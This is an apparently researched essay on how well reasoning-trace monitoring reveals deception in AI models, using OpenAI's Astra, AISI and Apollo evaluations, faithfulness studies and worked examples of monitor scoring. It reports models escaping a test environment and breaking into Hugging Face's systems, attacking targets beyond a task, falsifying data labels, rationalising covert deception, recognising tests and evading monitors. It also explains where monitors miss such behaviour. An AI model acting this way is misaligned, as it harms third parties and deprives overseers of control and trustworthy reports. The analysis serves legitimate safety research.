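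People outside OpenAI can read less of Astra's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, intends to monitor summaries of that reasoning during its cybersecurity evaluations. When it tested the model before release, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing on long simulated tasks. AISI warned that this problem could undermine its monitoring if it continued after release.

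OpenAI's documents describe only OpenAI's practice. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which called monitoring promising but imperfect and recommended more research. Their signatures show interest in the method at several companies, but not which models the other laboratories monitor or what happens there after an alert.

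### Traces as a record

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had already invested heavily in trace monitoring, but by its own account the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", so nobody was using the traces to raise an alarm.

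The traces still existed, and they became central to the investigation. OpenAI reviewed the models' reasoning, actions and final outputs, including those from earlier training runs, to find out how the behaviour had developed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, investigated independently. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, led Redwood's part of the work. He wrote in a post, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*, that a lack of traces "would have greatly undermined our investigation".

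Unlike a live monitor, an investigator knows that something went wrong and roughly where to look, and can spend weeks on a few records. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters argues from this difference that trace monitoring offers little practical protection, because being able to detect misbehaviour in one record does not guarantee useful alerts across millions.

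OpenAI partly answers this by reporting that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to act. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour. If the system in the replay had those improvements, the result is better evidence about a repeat of the incident than about a new kind of failure. Küsters is right that examples from single records can't show whether the protection is small. That depends on how many real cases the monitor catches, how many false alarms it raises and how fast people respond, all of which can be measured.

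### Traces in safety tests

Testers also read traces to interpret test results. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, with access to its traces for two of them. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in about half of its samples that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw, which might have reassured someone who saw only Astra's actions, were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. It cited both Astra's awareness of being tested and the short time available for testing.

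In simulated cybersecurity tests, AISI used reasoning traces to tell whether Astra acted without permission knowingly or through a misunderstanding. Astra often asked the user for permission before taking certain actions, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some cases, its raw trace identified the messages as automated. Without the trace, it might have seemed that Astra had mistaken them for consent.

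Traces can also help people attack a model. OpenAI's internal testers read Astra's reasoning while trying to get it to break its safety rules, to see why an attempt had worked or failed and adjust the next one. OpenAI regards this as a demanding test of its safeguards, because outside attackers can't see the raw traces.

OpenAI also tracks how often a model discusses in its trace how people will grade or monitor its work, which OpenAI calls verbalized metagaming. It looks more closely at cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that defeats the purpose of the test, for instance by behaving well because it has worked out what the grader wants. OpenAI also follows these rates during training, and notes that a model may stop putting such reasoning into readable words. A falling rate could therefore mean that the model thinks about graders less often, or that it has stopped writing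 about them.

The same difficulty can affect comparisons between models. In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests also suggest that Astra is better behaved. But OpenAI also found that Astra's traces reveal less about misbehaviour than Sol's do. If the flags came from a monitor that relies on traces, some of the apparent improvement could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor failed to detect.

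### An extra layer or the main bet?

OpenAI's descriptions of monitoring seem to conflict. The Astra system card describes the model's alignment (how well its aims and behaviour match what people intend) as the primary lever against misbehaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer of protection. Three days later, in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) called chain-of-thought monitoring the company's "primary bet".

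These descriptions concern different problems. OpenAI relies on alignment training to prevent misbehaviour. Pachocki was discussing how the company can tell whether that training worked, especially in situations unlike those in the model's training. He argues that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise to new situations, so being able to check is arguably even more important than the training methods. OpenAI has mainly used chain-of-thought traces to do this.

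This makes the extra layer more important than the phrase suggests. If traces become less informative, OpenAI loses some of its ability to catch a misbehaving model and some of its evidence that the model seldom misbehaves. OpenAI has other evidence from its many tests that score what a model does without consulting the trace. It says its alignment evaluations made it confident enough to release Astra despite the decline in monitorability. But Apollo's doubts show that behaviour in a test is hard to interpret if the model recognises the test, and Apollo learned from the traces that the model had done so.

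Pachocki also explains how OpenAI has tried to keep traces informative. It aims to reward only the outcome of the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to censor its trace. OpenAI hid the raw traces of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect that rule, since a company whose customers read every trace would have a reason to train the traces to look presentable. Pachocki says a secondary reason was to stop others from training their own models on the traces.

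He nevertheless writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on trace monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down. People also now use them in ways that increasingly mix their reasoning with tool calls and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, since a customer will read them or another system will act on them, and this makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free from supervision.

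Pachocki still considers chain-of-thought monitoring critical for studying models like Astra, and he hopes to repair it. He also wants to train monitors that have direct access to the network's internals, which would bring OpenAI closer to the transparency tools of the earlier proposals. Tomek Korbak, his colleague and the first author of the 2025 position paper, described chain-of-thought monitoring as a core part of OpenAI's strategy against misalignment that "has no good substitute now". On its alignment research blog, OpenAI calls it a practical safeguard rather than a speculative one. The company has promised not to let monitorability fall further than some limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI has not explained how it would define that limit.

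### Watching a model and inspecting it

OpenAI checks models before release. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before employees could use it widely, and then went through a period of restricted use. These evaluations sample what a model does and writes in situations testers chose. Hubinger's proposals called for inspecting the network itself to establish whether the model was deceptive.

A running monitor can be useful even if nobody knows how to trigger bad behaviour in testing. In Christiano's RSA-2048 example, testers can't supply the factors that would set off the bad behaviour. If the factors turn up in real use, or a situation arises that nobody thought to test, the monitor will already be reading when the model's behaviour changes. The monitor helps only if the model then writes or does something recognisable and the system stops it in time.

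The assistant that secretly favours one supplier poses a different problem, because it writes fair reports as long as it expects scrutiny. A monitor will find nothing wrong in those reports, and can raise the alarm early only if the assistant writes down why it is waiting. Otherwise, the monitor's best chance may come with the first slanted report. Catching the problem then is probably soon enough for a sales department, but not for a system whose first failure could be catastrophic. An inspection before release would have to discover the preference while every report was still fair, which is much harder, but if it succeeded, it would prevent all the slanted reports.

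## How reliably does a reasoning trace reveal deception and other misbehaviour?

A monitor can catch a slanted sales report only if the trace or the assistant's actions contain evidence of the slant. To measure how often that happens, researchers need cases in which they already know what the model did and what influenced it. They have to construct most of these cases themselves, and their results depend heavily on how they do it.

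### Cases with a known answer

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The experimenters then compare the monitor's answer with a label they obtained another way.

In an intervention evaluation, the experimenters change the model's input and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, a manager's request might mention that the chief executive thinks the northern region did best. If the model then names the northern region much more often than it does without the remark, the remark influenced its answer.

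Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took.

In an outcome-property evaluation, the experimenters can check a property of the output directly. For example, they may set a coding task whose tests no honest solution should be able to pass. A model that passes them has presumably cheated, and the experimenters assess whether the monitor finds evidence that it intended to cheat.

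Some of the suite's evaluations look for flattery, bias, or lying and cheating. Others use ordinary tasks, and a monitor that can tell which theorem a model used might still miss a lie. Of the three kinds of evaluation, outcome-property evaluations come closest to detecting deception, the second task that the earlier proposals gave transparency tools.

Intervention evaluations are harder to score because their labels apply to groups of runs, not individual ones. Suppose the assistant names the northern region in 20 of 100 runs without the chief executive's remark and in 80 of 100 runs with it. The remark then accounts for about 60 of the 80 answers, but nobody can tell which 60, since the assistant would have given some of the answers anyway. If a monitor flags 60 of the 80, it may have caught every influenced answer, or it may have caught only 40 and wrongly flagged 20 that the remark did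 not influence. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) therefore derives upper and lower bounds on the share of influenced answers that a monitor catches, which here would be 100 and 67 per cent.

### Scoring the monitor

A monitor can fail by missing misbehaviour or by flagging harmless runs. The suite combines both in a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses and defines as

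g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless runs that it passes. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the bad runs and passes 90 per cent of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, one that flags nothing also scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because, if 5 runs in 100 are bad, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95 per cent of the time.

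Chance can distort the score when an intervention has little effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. Even if the intervention does nothing, the answer it favours will by chance come up more often with it in roughly half of all problems. The original scoring method kept those problems, and so penalised monitors for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

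One test of sandbagging wrongly suggested that monitorability fell late in a training run. Guan and colleagues checked the samples and found that many of the supposed cases of sandbagging were ordinary wrong answers, because the model had largely stopped sandbagging. They now use 60 per cent of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40 per cent to compute the score, so that a chance result in the first group doesn't also affect the score. They also withhold intervention results if fewer than 10 per cent of problems show an effect, and other results if there are fewer than three positive cases.

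These minimums become harder to meet as models behave better. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs of one of Apollo Research's simulated tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. A thousand runs of Astra would contain about two cases, too few to score a monitor on. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) had no cases to score in the only outcome-property dataset that OpenAI had released, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved there. Its good behaviour on that dataset leaves open whether a monitor would notice if the model did misbehave.

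### OpenAI's results in 2025

OpenAI found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Stronger monitors also did better, and giving a monitor more time to reason helped more when it could read the trace.

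One clear exception was Scruples, an evaluation of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user, where monitorability was very low. This gap is worrying because telling managers what they want to hear is one of the more likely ways for an assistant to get a sales report wrong.

OpenAI also looked for signs that training makes traces less informative. Monitorability rose at first and then changed little, but OpenAI examined only two large reinforcement learning runs and warned that much larger ones might have a different effect.

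Model size also mattered. A small model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. However, it uses more computing power and is perhaps somewhat less capable, a trade-off OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. It helped more when the monitor could read the model's trace for its reply than when it saw only the reply. A manager who suspects a slanted report would therefore learn something by asking the assistant about it, but would probably learn more from the new trace than from the answer.

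OpenAI acknowledged that each evaluation tests only one aspect of a model's reasoning, and that the results may not carry over to misbehaviour in real use. The tests may be unrealistic, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

### Astra compared with Sol

Nine months later, results on the same suite were less encouraging. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and compared Astra's traces with Sol's own. Astra scored lower than Sol at most trace lengths when the monitor read only the trace, and at most output lengths when the monitor had full context. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and final answers.

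Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its traces were more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out or weakened the evidence that the monitor needed. In several evaluations, including the impossible coding tasks, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length.

That comparison helps explain the drop, but the drop is still a problem. A company using Astra can set the model's reasoning effort but not how much it writes. At the medium setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment. If the assistant writes no reasoning before it leaves out a supplier's price rise, a monitor limited to traces has nothing to read.

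Even when its traces were as long as Sol's, Astra scored lower in two evaluations, one on destructive actions and the other on health questions in which the patient states an opinion. The intervention shifted Astra's answers across many runs, but the reasons in its traces appeared unrelated to the intervention.

In the sales example, the assistant might choose the northern region because of the chief executive's remark and then justify the choice with the region's growth rate. The growth rate could be correct and the argument sound, so a monitor reading one trace couldn't detect the remark's influence. Detecting it would require comparing many reports written with the remark to many written without it. A longer trace wouldn't necessarily help, because it might contain a more detailed version of the same justification.

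The models' wording also made a difference. On short traces from the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol said more explicitly that it was getting around the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think Astra's wording was necessarily deliberate concealment, and it attributes most of this particular gap to the monitor's threshold for treating a trace as suspicious rather than harmless.

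Astra's higher scores for actions alone are only partly reassuring. In two evaluations, its final answers mentioned the influence more often, which is a real improvement. In another, which gives the model a hidden harmful task alongside an ordinary one, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less well. Some other apparent gains came from the monitor misjudging Sol. The score therefore depends on how open a model is, how skilled it is at hiding, and how often the monitor makes mistakes.

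In most of these evaluations, nobody tried to make the model hide anything. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, the model sometimes went undetected. Scores from the ordinary evaluations therefore probably overstate how well a monitor would do against a model that was trying to deceive it.

### Influences that traces leave out

Traces that give an independent-looking reason are unfaithful, and researchers documented such traces long before Astra. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on later questions and never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed arguments for it.

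Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to reasoning models. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, found the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer, and checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Longer traces were more informative in OpenAI's suite, but in this experiment the traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it.

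Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. Depending on the model, the trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases. The low figures of 2025 therefore do not hold for every reasoning model.

The acknowledgement rate also varied with the type of hint. It was only 53.9 per cent for influential hints that appealed to the user's opinion, which fits the poor result on Scruples.

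A rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers. A keyword search can't establish that, but the results support reading the trace instead of relying on the answer. Some caution is warranted about the exact percentages, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

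Other researchers have warned that hint experiments can exaggerate how unfaithful traces are. Barez and colleagues mention this criticism but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out a different limitation, which is that these experiments plant one known cue and look for one effect chosen in advance. In ordinary use, nobody has planted a cue, and the monitor doesn't know which influence to look for.

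In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested 15 leading models without planting cues. They asked pairs of questions such as whether a river is south of a certain place and whether that place is south of the river. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both when asked about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly from the hemispheres for one question, but argued for the other that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

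Each of those traces looks reasonable on its own. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if the contradiction was pronounced across 20 responses and matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49 per cent of the 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when allowed to reason at length, on as few as 0.04 per cent.

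These rates are far lower than those from hint experiments, but they measure contradictions among all pairs, whereas the hint experiments measure omissions only in cases where an influence had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues also can't rule out that rewording a question just leads the model to recall different facts. As evidence against this explanation, they found that a model's internal activations partly encoded the lean towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

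Reasoning models may be less likely to disclose biases that nobody planted. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a related reasoning model on loan applications and found three biases in each that their traces rarely mentioned, including biases concerning race or ethnicity. The paper suggests that a model can notice and report an explicit hint more easily than a bias embedded in what it has learned. The comparison covers only one task and two models, so it isn't conclusive. But a learned preference for one supplier would probably resemble such a bias more than a hint, so the hint experiments may overstate how often a trace would reveal it.

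### Faithful traces and useful ones

A trace can be unfaithful in ways that don't matter to a monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips writing 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it. Barez and colleagues describe an interpretability study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying digits. That explanation is incomplete, but this kind of gap is unlikely to stop a monitor from noticing fraud in a sales report.

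Barez and colleagues object to treating traces as explanations without further checks, but not to using them for monitoring. They found the unchecked use in about 22 per cent of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought. OpenAI's position is close to this. Guan and colleagues care about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability, because they consider complete faithfulness unnecessary for a safety layer and difficult or impossible to measure.

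A monitor can also be wrong when the evidence is available. In the security study by Li and colleagues, the jury had a reference answer for each of the 59 tasks. Yet across the original test and repeats with two other models, it labelled only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In one case, the model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program underestimate the memory it needed. The claim is false because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, but the jury accepted it unanimously. Two people who assessed such analyses had moderate agreement, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15. More faithful traces might not have helped this jury, because it misjudged the text it already had.

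Reports of successful monitoring need equally careful checking. In the authority-hint study by Li and colleagues, a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong answer led the main model to choose that answer on 112 of 398 questions. The monitor's perfect score was based on only 22 cases, and the hint had changed the model's answer in half of them.

The answer-only rule matched that score because every changed case ended in the hint's wrong answer and every unchanged case ended in the correct answer, which the monitor had been given. The traces may have contained useful evidence, and 73 per cent of those examined mentioned the expert, but this test couldn't show whether the monitor needed that evidence.

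Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested this problem on a larger scale in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They collected 237 solutions to 79 difficult physics questions and used physicists and language models to identify where, if anywhere, each solution first went wrong. Eight monitors then looked for errors. Telling the monitors the correct answer raised their average accuracy, weighted equally between faulty and sound solutions, from 0.637 to 0.796.

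The improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer. The researchers found no evidence that knowing the answer helped with the 24 solutions that had a correct answer but a false step. These cases most resemble deception, because the result looks acceptable and the fault lies in how the model reached it. The sample is small, but a further experiment is consistent with this result. When Yeadon and colleagues told monitors that a solution's own wrong answer was correct, the share of faulty solutions the monitors flagged fell by about 66 percentage points, although the reasoning hadn't changed.

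A sales manager who knows the correct total could make the same mistake by passing a report that has the right total but a misleading account of one supplier. A test can show that reading traces helps to detect deception only if it includes cases in which the final output shows no sign of deception, and compares the monitor with a rule that ignores the trace.

An answer also has to specify what the monitor reads. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers of access: the network's internal computation, the raw trace, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation shown to users. Because a summary can lose or distort evidence, results from raw traces don't automatically apply to outsiders who receive only summaries.

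### The reasoning that a task requires

Many of the unfaithful traces come from questions that a model might have answered without writing anything. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier argument by Emmons and others that a monitor needs only the reasoning that the harmful action requires, not a fully faithful trace. On an easy task, the model may add the trace afterwards as a justification, but on a sufficiently hard one it can't reach the answer without writing down intermediate steps, so the trace is part of the computation.

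To overstate one supplier's performance in a way that will survive an audit, an assistant may have to work out which figures the auditors will compare, change several of them, and make the totals match. If it can't do this without writing out its reasoning, some of the plan has to appear in the trace. Following a hint in a multiple-choice question takes much less reasoning, so a model that follows a hint without mentioning it might still be unable to hide the longer plan.

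Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade traces from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The grades covered only traces that led to correct answers on difficult problems, because a confused model may write a confused trace without hiding anything. Five leading models of 2025 averaged 97 to 100 per cent of the maximum for legibility and 95 to 99 per cent for coverage.

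These high scores show that a trace contains enough reasoning to reach the answer, but the model may have used different reasoning. An assistant that chose the northern region because of the chief executive's remark could get full marks for a thorough argument about growth rates. Emmons and colleagues say that their measure doesn't test faithfulness or whether monitoring still works when a model tries to evade it, and they recommend separate tests for both.

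OpenAI tested the argument more directly by asking Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while doing a programming job. It chose problems that Astra needed at least 1,000 tokens of output to solve. Neither Astra nor Sol solved them without a monitor noticing. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide long, necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

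The argument is therefore strongest for complicated plots. Monitoring offers much less protection against misbehaviour that takes little thought, such as leaving out one price rise or recommending a favoured supplier when two offers are nearly equal. More kinds of misbehaviour become this simple as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. A series of small, easy distortions could damage a company as much as one elaborate fraud.

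### When misbehaviour is rare

A monitor can do well on a balanced test and still be of little use in practice. Suppose a laboratory monitors 100,000 runs, 100 of which involve deception. Its monitor catches 80 per cent of the deceptive runs and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the harmless ones, so it has the same g-mean² of 0.72 as before. Staff would have to review 10,070 flagged runs, 9,990 of them harmless, to find 80 deceptive ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

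Another monitor might catch only half of the bad runs but raise a false alarm on one harmless run in a thousand. It would produce about 150 flags, a third of them real. Its g-mean² is only about 0.5, but a small team could investigate every flag. The score is useful for comparing how much models reveal under the same conditions. A laboratory choosing a monitor also has to consider how rare the misbehaviour is and how many alerts its staff can handle.

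OpenAI's figures from simulated coding work suggest that it has set a strict threshold for serious cases. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 runs at the second-highest level of severity, and none at the highest. Even if all 34 flags were mistaken, the false alarm rate would be below 0.07 per cent. At the two lowest levels, the monitor flagged 13.62 per cent of Astra's tasks and 19.46 per cent of Sol's. These figures do not measure how many serious cases the monitor missed.

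Passing the monitor is some evidence that a run is good. In the invented example, 20 of the 89,930 unflagged runs are bad, or about one in 4,500, compared with one in 1,000 before monitoring. This reduction is useful if each run is a separate risk, as it might be when different models and users make unrelated mistakes.

Deceptive alignment is different because one model produces all the runs, so the monitor's misses may be correlated. If the monitor had an independent 80 per cent chance of catching each slanted report, an assistant that slanted three would escape notice only 0.8 per cent of the time. But an 80 per cent catch rate could also mean that the monitor always catches four kinds of deception out of five and never catches the fifth. An assistant that used only the fifth kind could slant three hundred reports, each with a plausible reason that seemed unrelated to the others, and the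 monitor would pass them all.

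## Can a reasoning trace, or a tool that reads activations, show what objective a model has learned?

In the earlier proposals, developers would use transparency tools to look inside the reward model, to see what earns a high score, and inside the agent, to verify a property that rules out deception, such as myopia. A reasoning trace can help with either check only if the network being checked produces one, and many reward models don't.

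### Checking what a reward model rewards

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a number. Given the finished sales report, the reward model might return 7.2, without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read.

Developers can still learn something by changing one feature of a report at a time. Suppose they remove every "probably" and "roughly" from a cautious report, leave the figures alone, and find that the score rises by 1.5. Under the usual rule for comparisons, the reward model then predicts that people would pick the more confident version σ(1.5), or about 82 per cent, of the time. If the same thing happens with hundreds of reports, the developers know that confidence raises the score, and they can learn this without a true score. But this method only finds preferences for features that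 somebody thinks to vary, and nobody would test for a preference for one supplier's name without already suspecting it.

A transparency tool could help here, because a reward model has activations even if it produces no text. If the tool showed that a supplier's name had a strong effect on the score, the developers would know what to test next.

Some reward models write an assessment before they give a score. For example, a reward model might write that a report's totals match the spreadsheet but that the report omits a price rise, then score it 4 out of 10. This is much more useful to developers than the score alone, because they can check whether the price rise is real and whether the reward model misunderstood the request. They can also search thousands of assessments for signs of a criterion that nobody intended, such as praise for a decisive tone.

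The assessment doesn't establish that the reward model scored the report for those reasons. Suppose the developers pad a report with two pages of repetition and its score rises from 6 to 7.5, but both assessments mention only its accuracy as a strength. The added length raised the score even though neither assessment mentions it, just as a planted hint can change a model's answer while the trace gives other reasons for it. The developers could also delete the complaint about the price rise from an assessment and have the reward model continue from there. If the score stays at 4, the complaint probably didn't lower it.

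These gaps matter because the agent trains on the score, not the assessment. Training may also push the agent towards kinds of report that the reward model has rarely been given, and the reward model's reasoning about one report is weak evidence of how it will score a very different one. A reward model that reasons is also itself a capable language model, and Hubinger wanted to verify that the reward model isn't searching for ways to satisfy an objective of its own. A sensible explanation of a low score can't establish that.

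### One report and a lasting objective

An agent's trace covers one episode, a single run of a task from the request to the finished report. A learned objective is a disposition, so it concerns what the agent would do across many episodes, including some that never happen, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

For an ordinary report, the assistant that aims at accuracy and the one that aims to agree with the client's spreadsheet might each write that it will add up the regional totals from the spreadsheet. Both traces could be completely faithful without showing the difference in aims, because neither assistant has had a reason to consider what it would do if the spreadsheet were wrong.

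A trace is more likely to expose an objective that the assistant actively thinks about. Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that their assistant secretly favours one supplier, and they expect such an assistant to mention its preference in one trace out of 200. If they read 200 traces and find nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. After 1,000 clean traces it is below 0.1 per cent. But if the assistant would never write the preference down, clean traces are equally likely with or without it, and the chance is still 10 per cent after a million of them. The developers' confidence therefore depends almost entirely on how often such an assistant would mention its preference, which they have no good way to measure.

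A single revealing trace can be much more informative. If the assistant writes that it will be fair until training ends, the developers have a strong reason to stop and investigate. They would still want to know whether the thought recurs and the assistant acts on it, because a model can write such a sentence while playing along with a scenario in its prompt.

Testers can learn about a model's disposition by varying the circumstances and seeing what changes. Apollo Research did this with GPT-6 Astra, which had falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of the simulated research task. Apollo ran the task another 20,000 times with a prompt that explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and according to OpenAI, Astra falsified no labels. At the original rate, it would have done so in about 34 runs, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference.

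That result is encouraging about Astra's behaviour, but it is consistent with more than one objective. A model whose objective is to avoid harm would stop falsifying labels once the harm was explained. So would a model whose objective is to please graders, if it took the explanation as a sign of what they care about. When questioned after the original runs, Astra sometimes repeated false claims to a person or withheld corrections, which suggests that at least some of the false labels weren't simple mistakes.

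The UK AI Security Institute found a similar dependence on wording. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In a subset of runs where such behaviour was more likely, Astra considered the limits of the task in every trace, yet often went beyond them. It hadn't simply overlooked the limits, but the traces don't show what it was pursuing that outweighed them.

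### Reasoning about graders

Reasoning traces sometimes contain thoughts that bear directly on a model's objective. One kind is metagaming, which is reasoning about how people will grade or monitor the work. OpenAI took the name from tabletop games, where metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

If a manager reads that the sales assistant is considering how its report will be scored, there are several possible explanations. High scores might be the assistant's objective, or they might protect some other objective, or it might just be using the likely grading criteria to work out what the manager wants. OpenAI acknowledges that it may be hard to tell whether a model treats such reasoning as an end or a means. In deceptive alignment, good scores are a means, so somebody verifying a model's objective needs this distinction most.

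OpenAI found that the topic of the reasoning also varies. In one test, it placed a vulnerable but off-limits system near the one the model was supposed to attack. Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the trap had been set up. A count of metagaming doesn't distinguish between these topics. OpenAI's narrower measure, oversight gaming, is meant to identify cases where the reasoning leads to the behaviour, but the monitor has to infer this from the trace, and OpenAI notes that the monitor's judgment isn't a causal test.

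Metagaming is more clearly useful as a warning about test results. OpenAI suggests treating a test in which a model metagames much like one whose questions the model saw during training. In Apollo's tests at the second-highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5, an older model used for comparison because Apollo had no access to Sol's traces. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent. Apollo gave little weight to Astra's low rates of misbehaviour partly because this awareness was so common.

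One partial check is to look only at runs where the model didn't mention a test. In OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding tasks, Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of runs and Sol in 2.8 per cent. After excluding every task where either model had shown such signs, OpenAI still found about 57 per cent fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra's better record is due to its recognising the tests, but OpenAI could exclude only tasks where a model had put its awareness in writing.

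Comparing runs in which a model shows awareness of being tested with runs in which it doesn't can also mislead. Apollo Research first found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in samples where it showed this awareness, which suggested that it behaved well because it had noticed the test. A second analysis with improved graders, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, traced the correlation to differences between the test environments.

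An invented example shows how that happens. Suppose a model recognises test A in 80 of 100 runs and test B in 20 of 100. It misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs on test A and 20 per cent on test B, whether or not it recognises the test. Across both tests, the model misbehaves in 8 of the 100 runs where it recognised the test and in 17 of the 100 where it didn't. Awareness seems to roughly halve misbehaviour, although it has no effect in either test.

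Apollo's GPT-5 traces also contained more direct evidence. When asked to report a refrigerator's temperature, the model invented a backup refrigerator and made up a reading for it. Apollo saw other cases in which GPT-5 rationalised a covert action while another part of its reasoning explicitly recognised the action as deceptive. A monitor could catch this, and it is strong evidence that the model knowingly deceived someone in that episode, but it does not show whether the model has any lasting aim that deception serves.

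All of this depends on models continuing to write such thoughts down. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Astra may notice more tests than Sol because it is more capable, but write about fewer of them because it uses far fewer tokens. The post also calls it plausible that Astra decides not to mention that it has noticed a test. Shorter traces alone can't establish this, because a model that writes less will leave out many things without deciding to hide them. Finding out whether the model had an unwritten thought requires looking at its activations.

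### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into short passages of English. It uses two language models, both adapted from the model under study. One takes an activation h and writes a description z. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing R(z). Training adjusts both to lower the average squared error:

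L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

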